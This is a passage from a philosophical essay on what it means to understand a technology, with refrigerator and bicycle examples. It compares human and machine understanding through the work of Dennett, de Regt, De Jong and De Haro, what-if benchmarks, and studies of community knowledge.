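Both biases are easier to fall into if we think of understanding as something a system either has or lacks, a view Dennett rejects. In his 2012 Atlantic essay, *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he credits Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with discovering "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produces intricate organisms without understanding anything. Before Turing, "computers" were people employed to do calculations, and they had to understand some arithmetic. Turing broke their work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without any understanding.

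Dennett thinks comprehension is built from many competences. This reverses the usual view of education, in which children become competent by first comprehending. He thinks that is nearly always the right way to teach people, but that it makes us wrongly assume all competence comes from comprehension. In his terms, a computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when a program instructs it to. An operating system sorta understands that it is correcting errors, and a chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Each level is built from the ones below it, and at some point the whole deserves to be called comprehending.

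Dennett finds no principled line where true comprehension starts, even in people. He says that a small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and that he sorta understands $E=mc^2$. A driver could likewise be said to sorta understand a car. This helps the parity argument, because it means that no threshold of understanding has every driver above it and every machine below it.

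It also makes the argument's conclusion much weaker. If a processor is on the scale, being on it requires little understanding, and a language model could be far below a driver or far above one. In 2012 Dennett thought robots had not yet reached "real" understanding, though they were getting closer.

Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, also warns against inferring comprehension from competence. The primatologist Frans de Waal had argued that if chimpanzees behave like us, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes are at work. Dennett agrees that this is the simplest assumption but recommends setting it aside. Because competence without comprehension is so common in nature, he thinks researchers should start by assuming that animals lack human-level comprehension and look for evidence against that. His reasoning about animals seems to apply equally well to machines.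 If it does, a model that answers like a driver has shown competence, but that doesn't establish how much it comprehends.

### What follows when people fail too

Suppose a critic says that a machine doesn't understand bicycles because it drew one with the chain in the wrong place. A defender replies that many people do the same. If those people understand bicycles, then drawing the chain correctly isn't necessary for understanding them, and the critic's argument fails. But a parrot can't draw a bicycle either, and people's mistakes give us no reason to think the parrot understands bicycles. To show that the machine does, the defender needs a fairer test that the machine can pass.

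How much the reply weakens the critic's evidence depends on how *often* people fail. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that someone lacks understanding by

$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{no understanding})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{understanding})}$$

Suppose that everyone without understanding fails. If 2% of those who understand also fail, a failure multiplies the odds that someone lacks understanding by 50. If 44% of them fail, as in Lawson's drawing task, assuming all her non-experts understood bicycles well enough to use them, a failure multiplies those odds by only about 2.3, so it is weak evidence. The reply that "people fail too" is therefore stronger when more people fail despite understanding. It also assumes that machines with understanding would fail about as often as people with understanding, which nobody has established.

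Holding people and machines to the same standard can also lower our estimate of people, and some conclude that neither the driver nor the machine understands. Defenders of the shared standard can borrow Grimm's point that so strict a test would rule out much of our everyday understanding. Or they can accept part of the conclusion. Buckner compares neural networks to an unflattering mirror in which we can see our own defects, and Dennett is happy to say that he only "sorta" understands a famous equation. I find the second reply more convincing, but it gives up the idea that people's understanding is a settled benchmark for machines.

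Equal scores can also come from different abilities. An examiner who watches someone drive for half an hour will license them to drive in snow, on motorways and in towns they have never visited. This is reasonable because people who pass the test can usually handle those conditions too. A machine that drives equally well for half an hour might not, and examiners don't have long experience with such machines. The same problem applies to explanations. Few people memorise an account of how a refrigerator works, so a person who explains it well probably understands it. A language model that gives the same explanation might only be repeating its sources, like Pritchard's boy.

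Defenders can reply that this is a reason to ask better questions, and that it applies to people too. Teachers who suspect a student of cramming change the problem, and researchers can do the same with a model. If the model still succeeds, defenders see no reason to hold its unfamiliar methods against it. Lin similarly recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably and testing whether it still performs well when the task changes.

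This reply is a good one, but it changes what "the same standard" means. We now have to demand equally good evidence of the same ability, rather than the same score on the same test. Getting that evidence may require different tests for people and machines.

### One question and two yardsticks

*Understanding Is a Process* notes that benchmarks may compare an AI system with an ideal or with human-like ability. The choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the system understands. Suppose a researcher asks an average refrigerator owner and a language model how the temperature of a sealed kitchen would change if someone left the refrigerator door open all day.

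The kitchen would get warmer. A refrigerator moves heat from its inside to the coils on its outside, and the electricity that drives it also ends up as heat:

$$\text{heat released} = \text{heat removed} + \text{electricity used}$$

If it uses 100 watts to remove 200 watts of heat from the air inside it, it releases 300 watts into the kitchen. With the door open, the 200 watts come from the kitchen too, so the kitchen gains 100 watts overall. The researcher gives one point for each of the following:

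- the kitchen gets warmer
- the refrigerator moves heat from the inside to the outside
- the electricity it uses also becomes heat
- the kitchen gains heat at the rate at which the refrigerator uses electricity
- the motor keeps running, because the inside never gets cold enough for it to stop

The owner earns one point for saying that the cold air would cool the kitchen and the motor would run all day. The model earns three for answering that the kitchen would get warmer, because the heat from inside comes out at the back along with heat from the motor. The researcher also asks the same question of a child who has memorised the model's answer without understanding it.

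| Who answers | Points | Ideal expert (5 points) | Average owner (1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Language model | 3 | Fails | Passes |
| Child reciting the model's answer | 3 | Fails | Passes |

The model fails when compared with the ideal expert, and a critic might conclude that it doesn't understand refrigerators, but the owner fails by more. It easily passes when compared with the average owner, as does the child, so a defender who says it understands refrigerators better than most people do would need more evidence. The model's missing points don't prove much either, because nobody asked it how much warmer the kitchen would get. The researcher should ask everyone the same follow-up questions before concluding that anyone doesn't know.

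A better follow-up question changes the situation. Suppose the refrigerator stands in a hole in the kitchen wall, with its open door facing the kitchen and its back outdoors. The heat then goes outside and the kitchen gets cooler, as with an air conditioner. The child, who can only repeat the first answer, gets this wrong. The owner, who still thinks a refrigerator simply lets out cold air, gets it right for the wrong reason. Getting both questions right and explaining why the answers differ is much better evidence of understanding than scoring three points on the first question.

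A current language model might well earn all five points on the first question, and would then pass whichever standard the researcher used. The researcher would still need questions like the second one to distinguish the model from a child with a very good memory.

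## The view that being able to use a tool is a way of understanding it

A refrigerator owner who wrongly expects an open door to cool the kitchen still keeps the milk cold, lets soup cool before putting it in, and shuts the door quickly in summer. Some people think that using the refrigerator competently is already a way of understanding it, and that the owner and the engineer understand different things. They disagree with people who want a single standard for owners and machines, who treat the owner's mistake as a gap in understanding that we overlook.

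### The flute-player and the flute-maker

An ancient version of this view appears in Book X of Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates says that only the horseman knows what reins and a bit should be like. Even the cobbler and the smith who make them don't know, and neither does a painter who paints a picture of them. Socrates reasons that the excellence of any implement depends on its use, so the user knows it best. A flute-player, for example, tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker follows orders. The player knows what makes a flute good, while the maker has only correct belief, picked up from the player.

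Socrates is talking about how good a flute is. In modern terms, he credits the player with better functional understanding than the maker. He does not discuss mechanistic understanding, such as knowing why covering a hole lowers the note, which a maker might have when the player doesn't.

Zhu (2025), in *A Call for Technological Understanding*, reviews the philosopher Peter Kroes's reasons for doubting that a maker could work out a technology's function from a perfect understanding of its mechanism. One structure can serve several functions, and different structures can serve the same function, so a description of the parts doesn't imply what a thing is for or how it *ought* to work. A person could study the complete circuit diagram of an alarm clock and never learn that it is supposed to wake someone. So an engineer who knows only the mechanism also has an incomplete understanding of the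 technology.

Plato's example gives less support than it seems to for the claim that ordinary users understand their tools. His flute-player has tried many flutes and can tell the maker what to change, but most people could tell a refrigerator engineer little beyond a complaint about noise. Bengson, in *The Unity of Understanding*, similarly chooses an "exemplary" musician, who understands her instrument and how to play it, rather than a beginner.

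The passage also counts against crediting language models with understanding. Plato is mainly criticizing poets, who know nothing about shoemaking or commanding an army but describe them so well that they impress people who judge only by words. He ranks these imitators below both users and makers. An AI system that operates things would have a better claim to the flute-player's place than one that only describes them.

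### Skill in using a theory

The modern version of the view began as the philosopher Henk de Regt's account of how scientists understand nature. His book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) treats understanding as the ability to use a theory to explain something. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates his two criteria for understanding and examines how well they fit nine fields, from mathematics to engineering.

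According to the first criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they value it for qualities that help them use it, so intelligibility depends on their skills and background knowledge as well as on the theory.

Scientists need a theory they can use because theories don't produce explanations on their own. For example, astrophysicists have tried to explain why some signals from stars torn apart near massive black holes contain visible and ultraviolet light. They used general relativity to calculate how the gas moves, but they also had to choose assumptions about the star's structure and how the gas gives off light, because neither the theory nor the observations determined them.

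Under the second criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see, without working out by how much, that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

Passing this test is sufficient but not necessary to show that a theory is intelligible. De Regt and colleagues think that the test suits physics best and that fields with fewer quantitative theories may need different tests.

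### From theories to devices

De Jong and De Haro (2025) apply this account to technology in *Technological Understanding*. They posted the paper as a preprint in March 2025, along with the follow-up that contains the taxi driver, and the journal *Synthese* accepted it in February 2026. They start from an analogy between theories and technological artefacts, which are designed objects with a function. A theory is a tool for explaining phenomena, and an artefact is a tool for achieving practical aims. Using either tool well takes a cognitive skill, which they call understanding.

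They define an artefact $t$ as a combination of three things:

$$t = \langle X, P, a \rangle$$

Here $X$ is a physical structure, $P$ is the phenomenon it produces, and $a$ is the artefact's direct aim. The direct aim serves an ultimate aim $A$, which lies outside the artefact. In a refrigerator, $X$ includes the cabinet, compressor and coils, $P$ is heat moving from the inside to the outside, and $a$ is to keep the cabinet at about 4°C. $A$ is to stop food from spoiling, which people can also do by salting it.

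By De Jong and De Haro's criterion, people understand an aim technologically if they can achieve it by using an artefact. Strictly speaking, then, a refrigerator's owner understands how to keep food fresh, not the refrigerator itself. The criterion has some odd results. De Jong and De Haro say that people don't yet fully understand, in this sense, how to speed up drug discovery with quantum computers, because no machine can do it yet, however well physicists understand the quantum mechanics.

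A critic could reply that this changes the subject, since the dispute was about whether people understand their refrigerators. De Jong and De Haro answer that nobody can use an artefact successfully unless it is intelligible to them. Adapting de Regt's test, they say an artefact is intelligible to someone, in a given context, if that person can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. People who understand umbrellas can foresee that one will keep them dry in a shower but work less well in a strong wind. A radiologist can predict how changing an MRI scanner's settings will change the image, without running every possible scan.

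### Operation, design and innovation

In the follow-up paper, de Jong and De Haro distinguish three contexts by whether the aim and the artefact are already fixed. They test understanding in each with different what-if questions.

- In *operation*, both are fixed. Someone has a car and wants to stop at a traffic sign. The questions ask how changed circumstances, such as bad weather or a malfunction, would affect the car and how to drive it.
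- In *design*, the aim is fixed but the artefact isn't. The questions ask how a change to the artefact's structure would affect its performance, such as replacing a red laser in a measuring machine with a blue one.
- In *innovation*, both are open. The questions ask whether an artefact suits an aim. The people who turned radar equipment into the microwave oven had to see that something built for one purpose could serve another.

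De Jong and De Haro call the kind of understanding needed for innovation "functional". In Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's sense of the word, operators also have functional understanding, and designers need both functional and mechanistic understanding.

Operators sometimes need to know about mechanisms. People can send an email without knowing how a processor works, but a crane driver has to know how the angle of the slings affects the weight they can safely lift. If two slings share a load of weight $W$, and each makes an angle $\theta$ with the vertical, the tension in each is

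$$T = \frac{W}{2\cos\theta}$$

When a crane lifts a load on two slings that hang straight down, each sling carries half the weight. If the slings are spread to 60 degrees from the vertical, each carries a force equal to the whole weight, so a load that was safe before might now snap them. The driver doesn't need the formula but does need to know that spreading the slings increases the force on them. How much of the mechanism a user must understand depends on the device and the job.

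### The test applied to a refrigerator

Suppose a refrigerator draws 100 watts of electricity and moves 300 watts of heat out of its cabinet while its motor runs. The coils at its back release both as heat, 400 watts in total. The table sorts some what-if questions by who must be able to answer them.

| What if ... | Answer | Who must know |
|---|---|---|
| the power failed for an hour? | The food would stay cold if the door stayed shut. | User |
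| someone put in a big pot of hot soup? | The food around it would get warmer. | User |
| someone pushed the coils right against the wall? | Heat would escape less easily, so the refrigerator would cool less well. | User |
| the insulation were half as thick? | Heat would leak in about twice as fast, so the motor would run about twice as long. | Designer |
| the coils that release heat were inside the cabinet? | The cabinet would warm up, because it would gain 400 watts and lose 300. | Designer |
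| someone wanted to heat a room with it? | With the open cabinet facing outdoors and the coils indoors, the room could gain 400 watts of heat for 100 watts of electricity. | Innovator |

It is harder to say who must know whether leaving the refrigerator door open would cool a closed kitchen. It would warm the kitchen by 100 watts, because the refrigerator would remove 300 watts of heat from the air and release 400, with the extra 100 coming from the electricity it uses. A more efficient refrigerator wouldn't help. If it moved 600 watts of heat with the same 100 watts of electricity, it would release 700, and the kitchen would still gain 100.

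A refrigerator warms the kitchen even with its door shut. Heat leaks into the cabinet as fast, on average, as the machine pumps it out, so the net effect is that the electricity it uses ends up as heat in the kitchen. If the motor runs a third of the time, the kitchen gains about 33 watts on average. Opening the door makes the motor run constantly, which triples the gain.

Someone who just wants cold milk only needs to know that leaving the refrigerator door open will let the milk get warm, not what the net effect on the kitchen will be. That effect matters to someone with a different aim, such as cooling the room. De Jong and De Haro treat finding a new aim for an existing device as innovation, so opening the refrigerator to cool the kitchen is a failed attempt at innovation, even though it looks like ordinary operation because anyone can leave a door open.

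On this account, the owner's wrong answer shows only that they lack the understanding needed to redesign the refrigerator or use it for something else. They may still understand it as a user. This seems right, but it depends on how we describe the owner's aim. If the owner wants a cool kitchen as well as cold milk, the question about the door becomes part of ordinary use.

The same reasoning applies to Lawson's cyclists. Someone who draws the chain around both wheels is wrong about how a bicycle is built, but may still know exactly what will happen if they brake hard on a wet road. It would take experiments to find out whether learning the mechanism would also make them better at using the bicycle.

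### Whether this makes understanding too cheap

An obvious worry is that the account counts pressing buttons as understanding. Someone can start a washing machine by following written instructions to shut the door, turn the dial to 40 and press the green button. When the clothes come out clean, this person has achieved an aim by using an artefact. They can also predict, without operating the machine, that pressing the green button will wash the clothes. They seem to meet both criteria, although they know almost nothing about washing machines.

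De Jong and De Haro can reply that understanding comes in degrees. The person with the card has very little, and what-if questions would show this. They wouldn't know what to do with a woollen jumper, or why the door won't open when the power fails halfway through a wash. In Wei's logic of understanding, this person could meet a very low standard without meeting the everyday one. Wei doesn't say what makes one standard higher than another. One option is to ask how well a person's explanation applies when circumstances change, and what-if questions test something similar.

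This reply is reasonable, but it means that we learn very little from hearing that someone understands a washing machine "to some degree". It also requires a way to measure the degree. De Jong and De Haro propose the number and complexity of the questions a person can answer correctly, and they count more specific questions as more complex. That can't be quite right, because a specific question can be easier than a general one. Any owner can say whether the refrigerator is colder at setting 4 or setting 5, which is a very specific question. It is much harder to say whether greater efficiency would stop an open refrigerator from warming the kitchen, though that question is much more general. A person could also answer a thousand questions about the settings without understanding anything else.

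Memorised answers raise another difficulty for De Jong and De Haro. They say that technological understanding *consists* in correct what-if inferences, and isn't merely shown by them. Yet they also say, in a footnote, that a driver must see why petrol will ruin a diesel engine, not just know that it will. A driver who has only memorised this fact can still correctly answer "What if I filled the tank with petrol?" So a correct answer isn't always the kind of inference they have in mind. They need to add that the person worked out the answer from some grasp of the car, and could do the same for a new question.

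*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart 2025) would exclude the person with the card in a different way. Stuart thinks practical understanding requires skills, which people can learn and partly control, rather than just an ability to get results. People must also be responsible for having those skills, and in science, developing them has to deserve praise. Someone who follows a card has done little to earn the result, unlike a launderer who has learned to handle different fabrics.

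### Other accounts of understanding through use

According to de Jong and De Haro, Mieke Boon argued in 2009 that de Regt's test defines intelligibility too narrowly, as recognising a theory's consequences. She argued that a broader definition would be the ability to reason with the theory to solve relevant problems. Her criticism seems even stronger for devices. De Jong and De Haro's test runs forwards, from operating a device to the consequences, but a repairer often has to reason backwards. If a refrigerator's motor is running but the milk is warm, the cause might be a worn door seal, dusty coils or a loss of refrigerant. Someone who can find the cause understands something important about refrigerators. The account could easily include this ability, since de Regt allows other tests, as do de Jong and De Haro.

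Zhu disagrees with de Jong and De Haro about what people understand. For them it is a practical aim, while Zhu is interested in how people make sense of their interactions with things. What a thing means to someone depends on what it lets them do (its "affordances"), on the context and on the person. For example, someone sitting on the floor can use a chair as a table, and someone with clothes to hang can use the handles of a treadmill. Zhu argues that handling tools is a more basic way of knowing the world than science, and that people usually perceive and manipulate things directly, without forming theories about them.

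This exposes a weakness in a test that asks for predictions in advance. Someone facing an unfamiliar coffee machine may not know what its buttons do, but try a few and be making good coffee within ten minutes. They would have failed the test at the start, although they are clearly good with coffee machines. But Zhu presents the account as preliminary, and it doesn't offer a way to tell when someone has misunderstood a device. De Jong and De Haro's what-if questions do, which makes their account more useful for comparing people with machines.

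Westerblad (2026), in *Instrumental Understanding*, defends using instruments whose workings are opaque. Such instruments extend what scientists can sense and think. Westerblad accepts that their opacity may hinder some kinds of scientific understanding, but argues that they can still extend practical understanding because of the functions they serve. In joint work, Westerblad applies a similar idea to scientists who work with deep learning models such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These scientists have learned principles for designing reliable models, and Westerblad and co-authors argue that this is a form of understanding that doesn't depend on having an explanation. De Jong and De Haro are stricter and hold that technological understanding generally requires some scientific understanding, though how much depends on the task.

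### What the criteria imply for AI systems

A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C by switching a boiler on and off. If using an artefact to achieve an aim were enough for understanding, the thermostat would understand how to heat a room. The intelligibility requirement rules this out, because a thermostat only reacts when the temperature falls and can't anticipate what would happen if someone opened a window.

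AI agents are a harder case. An agent is a language model connected to other software that lets it run commands, fill in forms or control devices. Suppose an agent is about to delete all the temporary files in a folder. A researcher could first ask it what would happen if another program were still using one of those files, then check the prediction by running the command on a disposable copy of the folder. This closely matches the test of recognising consequences without operating the artefact. De Jong and De Haro designed their account for physical objects and left software for later work, but they expect the account to extend to software.

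The researcher could also vary the questions by context. Asking what the agent should do if a website moved its "confirm" button tests whether it understands how to operate the site, while asking what would go wrong if the site stored dates as plain text tests whether it understands the site's design. An agent might do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, as people do.

A language model that only answers questions has never operated a refrigerator, but de Jong and De Haro separate the cognitive skill of recognising how to use an artefact from the physical ability to use it. If the model can reliably work out the answers to new what-if questions, their account gives no obvious reason to deny that it understands refrigerators, as a user or even as a designer. An account that credits ordinary users with understanding therefore also makes it easier for machines to count as understanding,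 although Plato would have called the same model an imitator.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues had already applied de Regt's account to machines in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). They proposed two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that an "android" had gained scientific understanding. The first is that it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert, which is how they think scientists recognise understanding in one another.

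Both conditions have problems. Seeing the answer without calculating suggests insight in a person, but everything a computer does is computation, so it is unclear what the machine would have to avoid. Perhaps it would have to reach the answer without running a full simulation. The second condition is too weak if it only requires that an expert gain understanding from the machine, because an expert can also gain understanding from a textbook, which doesn't understand anything. The expert would at least need to ask the machine questions that its makers hadn't prepared it for.

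*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring degrees of understanding. The benchmark would test three abilities that together make up understanding of a phenomenon. The examples here apply them to the refrigerator.

1. The person or machine has a sufficiently complete picture of the phenomenon. *What* questions test this, such as "What does the compressor do?"
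2. They can produce explanations that are consistent and fit the evidence. *Why* questions test this, such as "Why are the coils at the back warm?"
3. They can draw a broad range of correct and relevant inferences about changed conditions. *What-if* questions test this, such as the one about the open door.

Barman and colleagues proposed combining such tests into a Scientific Understanding Benchmark for people, machine learning models, and people assisted by models. A driver with a language model on their phone could answer most questions about a gearbox, but it isn't obvious that the driver would understand gearboxes any better than before.

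Newer benchmarks test some of the same abilities. *SciPredict* contains 405 questions in physics, biology and chemistry that ask AI systems to predict the results of experiments without running them. This resembles the test of predicting what an artefact will do without operating it. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces WhatIfBench, which has 220 open-ended what-if questions, 113 of them about science and technology, including engineering systems. The benchmark scores both the final explanation and the causal steps leading to it. This should help catch answers that are right for the wrong reason, such as an owner's correct guess based on a false idea of how refrigerators cool.

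In November 2025, Middlebrooks reported in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that De Regt was still working on a common benchmark for understanding in people and machines. According to the notes to their interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, understanding in De Regt's sense doesn't depend on subjective awareness, which is why he can try to measure it in AI systems. Anyone who thinks understanding requires awareness will say that the benchmark measures something else.

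Stuart also argues that current and near-future algorithms lack practical understanding, because they have no skills for which they are responsible, though they can help people gain it. Drivers and machines do differ in this way, but how much the difference matters depends on why we want to know whether a system understands. Someone deciding whether to let an AI system manage a hospital's vaccine refrigerators needs to know whether it can foresee what a power cut would do to the vaccines. Whether the system deserves praise for knowing this would make little difference to the decision.

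## The view that understanding belongs to communities

A nurse who stores vaccines in a hospital refrigerator knows what temperature they need. A technician knows how to find a leak in the cooling circuit, and an engineer at the manufacturer knows why the circuit is laid out as it is. None of them could keep the vaccines cold for years without the others. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that understanding belongs mainly to groups, and that each member has little of it alone. They think that when we say the nurse understands the refrigerator, we are partly crediting the technician and the engineer. If they are right, we can't fairly compare the nurse with a machine until we know whether the machine belongs to such a group too.

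### Relying on what other people know

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about the meanings of words. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. He could talk about elms because other English speakers can tell the trees apart, and he used the word as they did. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. In the same way, most people who wear gold rings don't know how to test for gold, but they can talk about gold because other people know how to test for it.

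In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that if a doctor has good evidence that a drug works, and a patient has good reason to trust the doctor, then the patient has good reason to believe that the drug works, without having the evidence or being able to follow it. He thought it would often be irrational for the patient to insist on working it out alone, since an untrained person would probably reach a worse answer. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. In such cases, he thought, either each author knows the result without having most of the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single author does.

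Hardwig was writing about knowledge, and showing that groups can *understand* things in the same way takes a further argument. Keil comes closer to providing one. He argues that individual scientists' theories have many of the same gaps as ordinary people's, and that science succeeds anyway because scientists divide the cognitive labour. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scans have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become the final results, and they trust specialists in the physics and computing. A molecular biologist may have to defer to experts on X-ray crystallography, bioinformatics and organic chemistry for one narrow project, and each of those experts defers to others.

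Keil stresses that deferring well takes skill. Neuroscientists ignore even earnest astrologers' claims about the brain, and a cell biologist doesn't consult anyone about whether a cell is moving. He thinks ordinary people have a similar skill, and that even young children who know little about mechanisms begin to sense which areas of expertise are worth having. According to Wilkenfeld and colleagues, Keil and colleagues also found that people sort possible experts roughly by academic discipline.

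Individual users can be better or worse at drawing on their community's knowledge. Suppose two people own refrigerators that run all day without getting cold, and neither has heard of refrigerant. One calls a repairer, describes the problem clearly and notices the next day that the repair hasn't worked. The other buys a new plug, although the refrigerator already has power. They belong to the same community, but the first makes much better use of it. Unless the community view requires this skill, it implies that a toddler in that community understands refrigerators as well as an adult who owns one.

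### Feeling that one understands because others do

People may not notice how much they rely on others. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016). They briefly described invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, and said either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that they did not. Participants then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. They were given no explanation in either case, so what the scientists knew should have made no difference. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives the average ratings for three of the four experiments.

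| Experiment | Participants | Scientists understand | Scientists don't understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 106 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 257 | 2.10 | 1.90 |

The second experiment had an extra condition, in which scientists understood the phenomenon but the government kept their explanation secret. The average rating in this condition was 1.77. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect occurs only when people could in principle get the explanation. But secrecy may only have weakened the effect, since 1.77 is almost exactly halfway between the other two averages, and a real difference of 0.14 could easily go undetected in an experiment with 106 people.

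The other two experiments tested alternative explanations. People might feel pressure to say they understand what others understand, or they might be rating how *understandable* the phenomenon is. So in the third experiment, Sloman and Rabb told 244 people that phenomena of this kind were either easy or hard to understand. People should feel less pressure to claim they understand something hard, but the effect was just as strong. In the fourth experiment, they shortened the descriptions and reminded people that a description is not an explanation, in case anyone had confused the two, and the effect remained. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, repeated the test in China, which they chose as a collectivist society, and report the result they had predicted.

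The effect is consistent but small. All the averages are near the bottom of the scale, so hardly anyone thought they understood helium rain. Unless the effect is much larger for things people use every day, it can explain only a small part of why people rate their understanding of familiar devices at 4 or 5.

The effect is also on how well people feel they understand. Sloman and Rabb say that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from other people's, which would make the higher ratings a mistake. Someone who thinks understanding belongs to the community could reply that the participants were right to give themselves some credit. The experiments don't show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same ratings.

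### What people use the word "understands" for

People seem less willing to credit others than themselves with understanding that depends on someone else's knowledge. In the Mercury experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, when Richard had merely been told the explanation, participants gave him more credit for knowing than for understanding. Three further experiments examined how much explanation people require before they say someone "understands", and what they might use the word for.

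In the second experiment, 99 adults read about a student called Edward. On Monday he has never heard of an asteroid being linked to the dinosaurs' extinction. At a lecture on Tuesday he learns that an asteroid impact caused it, but he can't say how. Next he learns that debris from the impact blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing normally. By the end he can explain the whole mechanism, including why other asteroids had no such effect. After each stage, half the participants rated whether Edward knew why the dinosaurs died out and half rated whether he understood why. Both ratings rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, but those for "knew" were higher at every stage after Monday.

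In the third experiment, 65 people rated eight characters who each lean on a keyboard and make an X appear on the screen. One of them, Dillon, can say only that pressing Alt and Z did it. Another, Damien, has learned more than anyone else about the software and hardware, down to the physics. Participants rated how far each character knew why the X appeared and how far each understood why. They also rated how useful each would be to someone facing a game-show question about making an X appear, a technical problem with a computer, or a difficult problem in economics. In the fourth experiment, 47 people answered separate questions about whether the character could *do* something and whether the character could *advise* someone else on it.

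Wilkenfeld and colleagues then calculated how closely each participant's ratings of knowledge and understanding followed their ratings of usefulness across the eight characters. The table shows the average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the character would be useful for | "Knows why" | "Understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: the game-show question | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Experiment 3: a computer problem | 0.68 | 0.74 |
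| Experiment 4: making an X appear | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Experiment 4: advising on making an X appear | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Experiment 4: solving a computer problem | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Experiment 4: advising on a computer problem | 0.62 | 0.72 |

All of these correlations are high, which is unsurprising, since Damien is better than Dillon at anything to do with computers. The differences between the columns are more informative. "Knows" and "understands" predict usefulness about equally well for making an X appear, but "understands" predicts it better for a new problem with the computer. The question about economics added little because 34 of the 65 participants gave all eight characters the same rating.

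Wilkenfeld and colleagues take this as support for their view that we say people understand something partly to mark them as worth consulting. They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't establish what the word "understand" is for. The samples were also selective. The researchers excluded 188 people from the first experiment, more than they kept in any of the four, mostly for reasons such as not finishing or misreading the story. In the last experiment they excluded 55 and kept 47.

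If they are right, "she understands how her car works" is roughly a recommendation to ask her about cars, including about problems she hasn't met before. That would be bad advice if all she can do is phone a mechanic. This counts against crediting individual drivers with what their community understands, but not against crediting groups. "That garage understands diesel engines" can be good advice even if one mechanic there knows only the fuel system and another only the electrics.

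This use of the word doesn't depend on whether the adviser belongs to a community. If a language model can diagnose computer problems it hasn't seen before, it is worth consulting, and we have the same practical reason to say it understands computers as we do to say Damien does. If it can only repeat what someone wrote about Alt and Z, it is like Dillon.

### Whether access to understanding is enough

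Sloman and Fernbach (2017) write in *The knowledge illusion* that much human understanding "consists simply of awareness that the knowledge is out there". Pritchard's example of the house fire is a problem for this claim. The boy knows that his parent understands how the fire started, and he could ask at any time, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down until he asks and follows the answer.

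Access can also make people overconfident. In a longer extract from the book, published in Nautilus, Sloman and Fernbach describe a study in which people searched the internet for answers to simple questions about finance, such as what a share is, and then played an investment game in which those answers were no help. People who had searched bet much more on their own performance than people who hadn't, but did no better and earned less. Doctors and nurses also told the researchers that patients who look up their symptoms know little more than other patients but are highly confident. This was the staff's impression, and the researchers didn't test the patients.

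AI systems may have a similar effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When people could see the advice, they almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Because the advice was always wrong, the fall in accuracy doesn't show how AI affects people's answers in general. But the rise in confidence suggests that people can mistake an answer they have been given for something they know.

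Sloman and Fernbach themselves warn that we confuse the knowledge in our heads with the knowledge we can get from elsewhere. We could only confuse the two if they were different, so the warning is in tension with the claim that understanding is often just awareness of what others know.

A more defensible version of the community view attributes understanding to the *group* and leaves open how much each member understands. Heidari and Mohseni adopt this version for science in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026). They draw on the philosophers Kenneth Boyd and Federica Malfatti, who hold that a group can understand something even if no member grasps all of it, because its members each grasp a part and depend on one another. Boyd warns that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. On this version, the hospital understands its refrigerators,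 while the nurse has only the functional understanding she needs for her work.

### Whether telling someone can make them understand

The parent could try to help the boy understand by telling him more. Philosophers disagree about whether telling someone something can pass on understanding, as it can pass on knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni side with those who say it can't, because people have to grasp things for themselves to understand them. On Alison Hills's fuller account, someone who understands why something is so can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. These are abilities, and people don't usually gain an ability by hearing a sentence.

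Boyd has argued that some understanding is easy to get from being told. Suppose a neighbour tells you that the bank is shut because of a public holiday. You understand at once why it is shut, and you can work out that the post office is probably shut too, because you already know how holidays affect businesses. The words "faulty wiring" would likewise be enough for an adult who knows that an electrical fault can make wires hot, but not for the boy, who lacks that knowledge.

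People outside philosophy seem willing to say that understanding can start from a lecture. Edward first heard about the asteroid in a lecture, and participants still rated his understanding highly once he could explain the mechanism. But to reach that point, he had to learn much more than the one sentence he could repeat on Tuesday.

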